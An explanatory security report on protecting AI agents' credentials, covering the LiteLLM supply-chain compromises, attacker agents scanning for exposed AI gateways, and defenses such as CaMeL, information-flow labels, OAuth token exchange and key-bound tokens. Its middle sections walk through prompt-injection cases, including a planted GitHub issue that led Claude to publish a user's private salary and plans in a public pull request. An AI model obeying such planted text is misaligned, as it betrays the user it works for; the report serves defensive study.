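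Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report only after 79 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

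The March attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image pinned its components to specific versions. So the attack mostly did not steal credentials from working gateways. Okta thought the most likely victims were individual developers trying out the software, and Trend Micro concluded that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure.

LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. They had to replace API keys, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and any other secrets in environment variables or configuration files. Removing the package was not enough, because the thieves already had copies and might have left a back door.

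Nobody has a firm count of the losses. Hartman estimates the campaign's losses at more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports only that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from 2,500 organizations.

### A key that nobody cancelled

LiteLLM's developers separated their build steps after March and began moving to short-lived publishing credentials. In October attackers got in again, this time through a store of agent credentials.

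*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that someone published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system that ran coding agents. The team soon removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the system and extract the GitHub token the agents used to open pull requests.

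That token came from GitHub's command-line tool and belonged to the owner of the GitHub organization, so agents that only needed to propose changes had a credential that controlled every repository. The attacker used it to collect more tokens, including those of two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

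The resulting release, version 1.107.0, came out on 21 October and contained malware that stole credentials. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the release, and that the malware also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. The official Docker images were infected this time, so the users who had escaped in March were exposed too.

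*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by then. Replacing those keys the next morning would have been too late.

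### Agents that search for gateways

Other attackers targeted the gateways themselves. On 13 November 2026 Amazon described a campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source tool for running AI agents that attack computer systems. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes how the agents searched the internet for exposed installations of LiteLLM, Dify (a program for building AI applications) and similar tools, extracted the AI providers' keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search.

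Most of the methods were simple. The agents looked for unfinished installations, management pages with no login, and gateways that still had LiteLLM's default master key. Encrypting the stored keys does little to protect them if a stranger can log in as the administrator.

Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon observed this through decoy servers that posed as AI models. The attackers' agents used the decoys as their own model, and so sent Amazon their instructions and notes on "hundreds of targets". Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from these decoys, not from victims. This evidence shows what the attackers tried more clearly than how often they succeeded. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) also documents attackers using ARTEX against real organizations.

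The agents gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because owners have usually cancelled them by then, but LiteLLM's own master key still worked after 136 days.

AI companies have faced theft from shared stores before. Hugging Face hosts AI applications called Spaces, and their developers store API keys with it as "secrets". Kenney and colleagues give 1 June 2024 as the date when Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to those secrets. The company advised affected users to replace their keys. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder copied or used every secret, but users couldn't rule this out themselves, so they had to act as if it had happened.

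### One vault or several

The best argument for dividing keys is that otherwise a single break-in exposes all of them. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a gateway whose database encrypts the providers' keys, but one "salt key" on the same machine decrypts them all. If the gateway also connects agents to tools, an intruder gets the tools' credentials too. Such a store is worth weeks of an attacker's effort, which a single key seldom is. Microsoft (2026) has observed intruders collecting secrets and database contents from LiteLLM servers.

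The best argument for keeping keys in one store is that their owner can find them. In March, the malware stole many keys that were scattered across ordinary files, and each victim then had to work out which secrets had been on the machine. Okta describes developers connecting agents to live systems with permanent tokens that no security team oversees, and nobody can replace a key they have forgotten. With a vault, the owner has a list of keys, can change each one in one place, and can check the log to see which keys a suspicious agent fetched. However, a thief who has both the master key and a copy of the database can decrypt everything elsewhere without leaving an entry in the log.

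To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a business has 40 keys, and each vault has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes everything inside. The business can keep all the keys in one vault or split them evenly among five.

| Arrangement | At least one break-in | All 40 keys lost | Average keys lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vault | 2% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Five vaults, unrelated risks | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million | 0.8 |
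| Five vaults, half of each one's risk shared | 5.9% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Five vaults, unrelated risks, poorly maintained (4% each) | 18.5% | About 1 in 10 million | 1.6 |

Dividing the keys doesn't reduce the average loss, because each key still has a 2% risk. It makes break-ins more frequent but smaller. If replacing a key takes 15 minutes, one person needs ten hours to replace all 40 and two hours to replace eight. In October, the attacker was testing stolen credentials in less than five hours.

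The chance of losing everything is tiny only if the vaults fail independently, and the third row is closer to what happened at LiteLLM. Five gateways that all installed version 1.107.0 would have lost their keys on the same day. Five vaults that open through the same cloud account, or that one administrator controls, also share much of their risk. The last row shows the harm when a small team has too many vaults to look after.

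A business gains most by separating the keys that would do the most damage together, and by giving each vault its own administrator and unlock method. The shop could keep the payments key and the GitHub token in separate vaults, giving the order-watching agent access only to the first and the coding agent access only to the second. An attacker who took over an agent with access to both vaults could use all the keys, just as if they were in one vault.

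## The GitHub incident in which an agent misused a key without leaking it

An attacker who can get an agent to use a key for him doesn't need to steal it. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this on 26 May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server, the program that connects agents to GitHub. Their report, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes how an agent put its user's private information in a public pull request. They used demonstration repositories, so no real user lost data, but the attack could work on any agent connected to the server.

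### From a public issue to a public leak

The demonstration account had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The attack took five steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue complaining that the game's author was not widely recognised. As a remedy, he asked the reader to look at the README file, or introduction, in all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.
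2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. Claude fetched the issues and read the attacker's text.
4. It then read files in the private repositories.
5. It opened a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read the result. The new text named a private project and gave the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

GitHub accepted every request because the credential permitted them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private data because the server operated through the user's account. According to Ganesan, the root cause was a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

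The user had asked the agent only to look at the issues. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have refused when the agent tried to read a private repository or open the pull request. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Those users would have approved the calls before the agent read the attacker's text.

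### Why custody didn't matter

Better storage for the token would have changed nothing. Three of the measures described earlier can be tried on the two requests that caused the leak:

| Measure | What it checks | Read a private file | Open the public pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keychain list | Is this program on the token's list? | Allowed | Allowed |
| Password-manager approval | Has the user approved this login for the session? | Allowed | Allowed |
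| Broker limited to GitHub's address | Is the request going to GitHub? | Allowed | Allowed |

The program was the right one, the user wanted it to use GitHub, and both requests went to GitHub. The agent didn't need to contact a server the attacker controlled, because GitHub published the stolen text.

A broker that also checks paths could have blocked the first request, since GitHub's ordinary API puts the repository's name in the address. But a path check limits what the agent can do, and it would work equally well if the agent held the token. In calls to the MCP server, the repository's name is an argument inside the message, so a broker in front of that server would also have to read the message.

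The same leak was possible in GitHub's next agent product, Agentic Workflows, even though it protected credentials much more strongly. The product launched in 2026 and runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a separate container that alone has access to the MCP credentials, and a proxy that keeps the model provider's token away from the agent.

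On 7 July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on this product and named the attack GitLost. An outsider could obtain data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public one, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the agent pasted the data into a public comment. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi points out that the attacker needed neither stolen credentials nor write access to anything private. He calls the agent "a credentialed actor", which was true even though the credentials were in another container.

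### What GitHub changed in its MCP server

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw. GitHub did make changes that block some versions of the attack.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain a secret, unless the user chooses to proceed. The scan could catch an API key in a pull request, but it would not have detected a salary. GitHub warned that it doesn't stop leaks of data other than secrets.

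In December, GitHub (2025) started removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues before the model reads them. This doesn't stop an attacker who writes instructions in ordinary sentences, as in the Pacman issue. The same release added an optional lockdown mode, which hides text written by people without permission to change the repository. Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also stop the shop's agent from reading a stranger's bug report, which the developer asked it to do.

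Lockdown mode also had a flaw on servers shared by several people. It ran its checks with the first user's credentials, regardless of who made the request, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible filter in Agentic Workflows. The filter ranks text by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The shop's developer could set it to hide strangers' reports, then let the agent see one by adding a label or a thumbs-up. She would make one decision per report instead of one per action, but she would have to notice the planted paragraph when she read the report.

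### Splitting the token

The keychain keeps one access list for each item, which is too coarse here because a single item, the GitHub token, gives access to the whole account. The developer can use the list to decide whether a program may use the account, but she needs separate tokens to let it into one repository and not another.

GitHub offers "fine-grained" tokens, which cover chosen repositories and have separate permissions for code, issues and pull requests. Its older "classic" tokens have broader scopes. GitHub advises using minimum scopes in its instructions for the MCP server, but the first scope it lists is `repo`, which covers all repositories. It also recommends a different token for each project.

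How the developer splits the token matters:

| Tokens given to the agent | Read private files | Open a public pull request | Leak through GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only token for all repositories | Yes | No | No |
| Read token for all, write token for the public one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One token for the public repository only | No | Yes | No |

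Separating read and write permissions protects the private code from changes but does not prevent the leak, as the third row shows, because the leak needs only permission to read private data and permission to write somewhere public. According to GitHub's documentation, Agentic Workflows already authenticates reads and writes separately, yet GitLost still worked. By default, Agentic Workflows agents can read only their own repository and public ones. To let an agent read other private repositories, the owner must supply another token. The agent can then read everything that token can access, unless the owner also sets a list of allowed repositories.

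A read-only token prevents the leak, but the shop's agent could not submit its fix with one. The MCP server also has a read-only mode, which Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents as an option for people who don't want to grant write access. This mode removes the tools that write but leaves the token's permissions unchanged, so a script that finds the token can still use them.

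Using one token per repository works only if each session can get just one token. Suppose the developer makes a token for each repository, stores them all in her keychain and puts the agent on every item's access list. If the stranger's text gets the agent to request a second token, the keychain would release it because the agent is on that list too. To prevent this, the developer would have to give each project its own configuration with its own token, or use a broker that assigns credentials by session.

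#### What splitting costs

For each token, the developer has to select the repositories, set several permissions, store the token and name it in the right configuration. If the shop had eight repositories and she wanted separate read and write tokens for each, she would have 16 tokens to create and later replace. At five minutes each, every round of replacements would take 80 minutes. GitHub's hosted MCP server is a more convenient alternative, and GitHub's guide to it promises "Sign in once with OAuth; scopes handled for you".

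The MCP server handles missing permissions differently for each kind of credential, according to a January announcement by GitHub (2026). With a classic token, it hides the tools that the token can't use. With a fine-grained token, it shows all the tools, and the agent discovers a missing permission when GitHub refuses a request. With OAuth, the hosted server requests additional scopes as needed. An injected instruction could trigger such a request, and the protection would then depend on the user refusing it.

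Some legitimate tasks also fail. If the checkout bug comes from a private code library, an agent whose token covers only the public repository can't read the faulty code. The developer can widen the token's access, but then private data and the stranger's text are in the same session again.

### Rules about where private data can go

Another way is to leave the token broad and control what the agent does with it during a session. Invariant Labs recommends a rule that compares each call with the earlier ones:

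```
block the call if an earlier call in this session
used a different repository
```

The agent could work on any of the shop's repositories, but only one per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have stopped the agent from reading the first private file, because it had already read the Pacman issues. The developer would manage one token instead of 16, though the agent still couldn't fix a bug that spans two repositories.

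A narrower rule allows the agent to read both and blocks only the leak. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent with only two of the three can't leak data in this way.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how software can enforce this with labels. Each piece of data gets one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources carries all their restrictions. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Alice and Carol another, only Alice may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels without using a model, so planted text can't manipulate the check.

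In Microsoft's replay of the GitHub attack, the labels on the agent's context change like this:

```
after reading the public issue:     untrusted, public
after reading the private files:    untrusted, private
request to post in public:          blocked
```

Work that stays within public repositories, or within private ones, isn't interrupted. The drawback again affects tasks that mix the two. If the shop's agent reads the private library and then submits a harmless fix to the public repository, its context has the same two labels as in the attack. The label covers the whole context, so the check can't distinguish this fix from one that contains private data. The software can ask the developer instead of refusing, and Microsoft suggests that the prompt show where the data came from and who would gain access to it. Such a prompt would give more information than the keychain's dialog and appear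 much less often.

Microsoft's sample policy for sending messages lets the agent share private data more widely when everything in the context is trusted, on the reasoning that no attacker can have prompted it. The model could still leak data by mistake. A stricter rule would bar any session that has read private data from writing to a public place. That would stop those mistakes as well as the attack, but it would block more legitimate work.

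These controls are only partly in use. GitHub's MCP server attaches labels if the user turns the feature on. GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for enforcing them, but only for some of that server's tools. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub Next admitted that its filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system recorded the movement of private data without restricting it. This may have changed after GitLost. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change dated 12 July, adds a setting that permits flows from private to public, which suggests that the system had begun to block them by default.

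### CaMeL: planning before reading

Labels restrict an agent that has already read the attacker's text. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps that text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that specifies every tool call. A second, quarantined model reads outside text and can summarise it or extract facts, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

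For the Pacman user's request, the program would fetch the issues and have the quarantined model summarise them. The planted instructions might distort the summary, but they could not add a step that opens private repositories, because the planning model never reads those instructions.

The attacker can still influence data inside a legitimate plan. If the developer asks for a fix to the reported bug, the plan must include a pull request, and the quarantined model might write harmful code for it. CaMeL can therefore also check each tool call against a policy, such as one that allows private data to go only to people entitled to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

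CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in its protection when agents give each other work. In their test, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and another sent a summary to a colleague. The first agent treated a planted database entry as data, but a coordinating agent copied the entry into its message to the second. The second agent treated the whole message as instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately.

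In October 2026 they reported results for five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
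| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The stronger models resisted nearly all these attacks unaided. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the results cover attempts to add new actions, not misuse of the actions already in a plan.

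The protection made agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. One reason is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool, and a developer would have to do the same.

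In *PACE*, published in October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues describe a newer design that checks each tool call just before it runs, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. It traces where the call's contents came from and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while reducing the share of tasks agents completed by at most three percentage points. These figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's because the tasks differ. The tested version was also looser than the one covered by their proofs, since it could restore some calls that the tracing had blocked.

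When Li and colleagues tested PACE's parts, they found that most of its security came from comparing the effects of the agent's actions with the user's request. That comparison suits the Pacman case, where the user asked the agent to look at some issues and it opened a pull request. It gives less protection when the user wants a public pull request and the attacker changes only its contents. PACE then depends more on tracing, and its search for private text recognises common encodings but not paraphrases.

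## Credentials that expire or cannot be copied

LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked after 136 days because nobody had cancelled it. A credential that expires within an hour stops working even if nobody cancels it. If it also works only from its owner's machine, a stolen copy is of little use even before it expires.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of best practices, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), engineers from OpenAI, Okta, Amazon's cloud business and other companies, call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such a key is a bearer credential, doesn't identify its user, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. The draft relies mostly on OAuth.

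### A token for one bug fix

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens and a service accepts them. An access token goes to the service with each request and typically lasts minutes or hours. A refresh token lasts longer and goes only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token in exchange. The authorization server may belong to the service or to an identity provider, a company or program that logs people in to many services.

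*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another with different permissions. Suppose the site hosting the shop's code supported this, and the developer asked her agent to fix the checkout bug.

1. She has already logged in to the authorization server in her browser and approved the agent's access to her repositories. The server issued a refresh token, which a separate program keeps where the agent can't read it.
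2. When the task starts, this program uses the refresh token to get a token that represents the developer. The agent runtime supplies another that represents the agent.
3. The program sends both to the authorization server, hers as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also specifies where it will use the new token and which scope it needs.
4. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues an access token that lasts ten minutes.
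5. The runtime adds the access token to the agent's requests. The code host checks who issued it, whether it has expired, whether it is meant for this service, and what it permits.

The access token might contain the following:

```
issuer (iss):     https://login.example
audience (aud):   https://code.example
subject (sub):    developer@shop.example
actor (act):      checkout-coding-agent
scope:            checkout:issues:read checkout:pulls:write
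expiry (exp):     14:10, ten minutes after issue
```

If the stranger's bug report leads the agent to try to open a private repository, the code host refuses because the token's scope covers only the checkout repository. The stranger could still get the agent to put harmful code in the pull request, which the token permits.

Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025) describes a product that works similarly. The user approves an application's access to, say, her Google calendar, and Auth0 stores the tokens that Google issues. When the application needs the calendar, it trades an Auth0 refresh token for a Google access token. Google's refresh token stays with Auth0, but the application must protect its Auth0 refresh token.

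A token exchange gives less protection when a client asks for several scopes at several services in one request, because the resulting token carries every scope at every service. If the code host and the payments company both used the scope names "read" and "write", a token meant for reading code and writing refunds would allow both actions at both services. The server should also make clients identify themselves, since otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

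An exchange does not link the new token to the old one, either, so if the developer withdrew her approval at 14:03, the agent's token might keep working until 14:10. Short token lifetimes limit this delay.

### Recording both the agent and the person

A shared static key also hides who used it. In Auth0's example, a database record is deleted and the log shows only `service-api-key-prod`. With a token like the one above, the code host can record that the agent opened a pull request on the developer's behalf.

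But the actor token is optional. If the client leaves it out, the new token identifies only the developer, and the service can't distinguish the agent from her. Jones and colleagues' standard calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity.

If the agent gives part of the job to a second agent, the next token can record both, with the earlier agent nested inside the later one. But services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the agents' authority, because the standard doesn't make each token narrower than the last. A token that permits reading documents and sending email also can't forbid combining the two, the kind of combination that caused the Pacman leak.

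Narrowing an OAuth token requires another request to the authorization server. *AIP* (2026) contrasts this with macaroons, a type of token whose holder can add restrictions before passing it on.

Services may also record the same delegation differently. Token exchange puts the agent in the `act` field, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation across token types.

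Even a perfectly consistent log could not show that a stranger's text prompted a request, because it would still list the developer as the subject and her agent as the actor.

### What MCP requires

The current version of the MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and covers only servers that agents reach over HTTP. For local servers, which communicate directly with the agent runtime on the user's machine, it still recommends taking credentials from environment variables, the method that exposes so many keys.

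The specification is much stricter for web servers that follow it. The client must identify the server in each token request, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. The server also must not forward the client's token to the service it calls. If the shop's agent used an MCP server to reach the payments company, that server would need a separate token for the company.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also protects the login itself by requiring the client to prove that it started the login it is completing. A thief who intercepts the temporary login code therefore can't redeem it. For programs that can't store a secret securely, such as many desktop applications, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the program uses it.

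The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them, and it uses ordinary bearer tokens. A server could therefore issue tokens that last a year and work from any machine without breaking a mandatory rule.

Permissions can also grow during a task. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the MCP server can list the missing scopes, and the client can request a new token. The client should ask for its earlier scopes as well as the new ones. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long tasks that need more access as they proceed. But an agent that needs write access once, early in a long task, may keep it until the end.

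The charter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization group lists topics for discussion that include token exchange on a user's behalf, scopes for individual tools, and credentials for local servers. The specification doesn't yet require token exchange, so an MCP server doesn't have to support the bug-fix token described above.

Support is patchy even for the existing rules. Few of the MCP servers in the Astrix survey used OAuth. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote in September 2026 that developers still widely omit two requirements: naming the server in token requests and checking which server a token is for. AuthZed, another vendor, cites a test by Obsidian Security in which only 4% of 660 authorization endpoints supported automatic registration of new clients. The July specification deprecates that method in favour of a file that each client publishes about itself.

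An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets a company's identity provider decide which MCP servers employees' agents may reach. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026), users also don't have to sign in each time an agent needs another service. Seven MCP servers supported the extension when it became stable in June 2026. To benefit from it, the shop's developer would need an identity provider and services that accept that provider's decisions.

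### Tokens that need a private key

A thief can use a copied bearer token until it expires. A key-bound token works only together with a private key held by the client. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe one way to do this:

1. The agent runtime creates a key pair and keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that never releases it.
2. When it requests a token, it includes the public key and a short signed statement, called a proof. The authorization server ties the new token to that public key.
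3. For every request to the service, the runtime signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the key with the one tied to the token, and compares the proof with the request.

If the payments company supported this, the proof for an order lookup would contain roughly the following:

```
method:    GET
address:   https://api.payments.example/orders/4417
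time:      14:02:31
ID:        a random value, different for every proof
token:     a hash of the access token
```

This resembles a login through ssh-agent, where the server also receives a signature but never the private key. A thief who copies only the token can't produce new proofs. If he also copies a proof, he can try to repeat that one request, but the service can reject a proof that is too old or has an ID it has already seen.

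The proof covers the method and the address but not the message body, where a refund request might put the amount. Fett and colleagues limited what it covers because different software can format the same HTTP message differently, which makes signatures over more of the message hard to check. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest.

Malicious code inside the client can still request signatures. It could create proofs dated in the future and send them to an attacker, who would use them with the stolen token from his own machine. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service recently issued, but this check is optional.

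Key binding doesn't stop prompt injection. If the stranger's text leads the agent to request a refund, the runtime signs the proof as it would for any other request.

### How long a stolen copy works

Suppose a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment in its life. On average he then has half its lifetime left:

```
one-year key:      12 months / 2  =  6 months
one-hour token:    60 minutes / 2 =  30 minutes
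```

Thieves also need time to collect and sort what they steal. If a credential lasts for a time L and the thief needs a time d (shorter than L) before he can start using it, he can use it for an average of (L − d)² / 2L. For a one-hour token and a 15-minute delay, that is 45² / 120, or about 17 minutes.

| Stolen credential | Thief starts at once | Starts after 15 minutes | Starts after five hours |
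|---|---|---|---|
| One-year key | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | None |
| One-hour key-bound token, used from another machine | None | None | None |

The last row assumes that the thief can't copy the private key and has no proofs prepared in advance.

Attackers sometimes take several hours to use stolen credentials. The attacker who released the malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. Any one-hour token that the malware copied in the first two hours would have expired by then. By contrast, most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later.

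Expiry gives much less protection against an attacker who is ready to act. An attacker sending one request per second can make 1,800 requests in 30 minutes, which could be enough to empty several repositories or refund every recent order. Malware that stays on the machine can also copy each new token as it arrives.

The calculation also fails if the thief gets the refresh token, because he can then keep obtaining new access tokens. That is why the refresh token in the bug-fix example stays outside the agent's reach. It also helps to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If the thief and the legitimate program both present the same one, the server can tell from the second attempt that the token was copied, and can cancel the grant.

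### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026 Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, which combines key-bound tokens with limits that a person signs. It builds on passkeys, which replace a website's password with a key pair. The user's device holds the private key, and the browser determines which site the key is for, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each use requires a person to make a gesture, such as touching a fingerprint sensor.

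#### Keys and destinations

The authenticator is a background process that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. It creates a separate key for each agent at each service and keeps it in secure hardware, such as the Secure Enclave on a Mac. In the shop, the agent's key for the payments company would not work at GitHub, and neither key could leave the laptop.

When the agent makes a request, the runtime passes the authenticator the destination, taken from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but can't choose the destination that the signature covers. If the stranger's text sent the agent to a fake payments site, the authenticator would have no key for that site. Factotum, by contrast, relied on the requesting program to identify the server correctly.

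#### Limits signed by a person

A key doesn't work until the developer has approved a set of limits for it, which Ganesan calls a mandate. For the payments company, hers might be:

```
key:                  the coding agent's key for the payments company
allowed:              look up orders
needs fresh approval: issue refunds
may delegate:         no
minimum assurance:    level 2
expires:              Friday, 18:00
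```

The authenticator shows the developer the mandate in plain language, and she signs a hash of it with her own passkey. Existing passkeys can do this without changes. The service stores the mandate with the agent's public key and can revoke the agent's access without affecting her own login.

To log the agent in, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs a one-time challenge from the service. The service repeats the check and confirms that a counter has risen since the last signature, because a counter that hasn't risen suggests that someone has cloned the key. If these checks pass, the service issues a short-lived, key-bound token.

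Suppose the stranger's bug report tells the agent to refund order 4417. The mandate requires approval for refunds, so the authenticator sends a summary of the refund to the developer's phone. Her approval would cover only that refund. She has a good chance of noticing the problem, because she asked for a bug fix and the summary describes a refund. If her mandate had allowed refunds without approval, this one would have gone through.

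#### Delegation

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent only if its mandate allows this. The second agent gets its own mandate, which can't add services or actions, extend the expiry or lower the required assurance level. Authority therefore can't expand as agents delegate tasks, which token exchange alone doesn't guarantee. If the developer moves a task from her laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key under an equal or narrower mandate, and the original key stays on the laptop.

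Withdrawing delegated authority is more complicated when several people share an agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that treats each delegation as a link in a network. In VERA, withdrawing one delegation ends a shared agent's access only if no other valid chain of delegations leads to the agent.

#### Four assurance levels

A service may want to know how well an agent's key is protected without having to understand every manufacturer's hardware. The authenticator therefore reports one of four levels:

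| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud provider's machine identity |
| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware, but other software on the machine is not isolated |
| 3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code |

A laptop would typically reach level 2. A package registry could require level 2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes anything. The levels measure how hard the key is to steal, so an agent at level 3 can still follow instructions in the stranger's bug report.

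#### Signed records

Each time the authenticator signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, the person whose mandate the agent used, the action, the target and the outcome. In the shop, these records would distinguish an order lookup made under the standing mandate from a refund that the developer personally approved.

Each record includes a hash of the one before, so deleting or altering a record breaks the chain. The authenticator signs the records with a key that the agent can't use, and sends the latest hash to the service at each login. The service then has its own evidence of what the log contained. An administrator can still stop the authenticator, but the records will show a gap. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, appear in the log only if the runtime reports them.

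#### An untested design

Ganesan has not built a full version of the authenticator, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people use it. The security argument is informal, although he plans to check it with protocol verification software.

He compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. He did not test these judgments, and at least two seem to depend on further conditions. He counts the GitHub MCP leak as contained because a mandate would limit the agent to named repositories, but that works only if the developer leaves her private repositories out of the mandate. He counts the Nx attack as blocked because the malware would have found no credentials on the disk. But the malware also started its victims' coding agents, and the authenticator trusts the agents it launches. To block the attack, the authenticator would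 also have to prevent malware from launching an agent through it.

The case for the design is stronger with Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to add itself to their packages. The design would make a stolen token useless on any other machine and require a person to approve each publication.

The threat model excludes an attacker with administrator control of the laptop, physical attacks on the secure hardware, a compromised identity provider, and a person who knowingly approves something harmful. Ganesan also acknowledges risks that remain within those limits:

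- Text planted by a stranger can make the agent misuse anything the mandate permits.
- Most desktop systems can't prove which process asked for a signature, so the check on local programs is weaker than the protection of the key.
- People may approve requests without reading them, as they do with other prompts, and nobody has tested these ones.
- Services could use the evidence about a machine's hardware to link its activity across sites. Sending only the assurance level reduces this but doesn't eliminate it.

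### Compared with the keychain

The authenticator treats every credential much as the keychain treats private keys, by using them for programs and never handing them over. It differs in the other parts of the design:

| Part | File-based keychain | Agent Authenticator |
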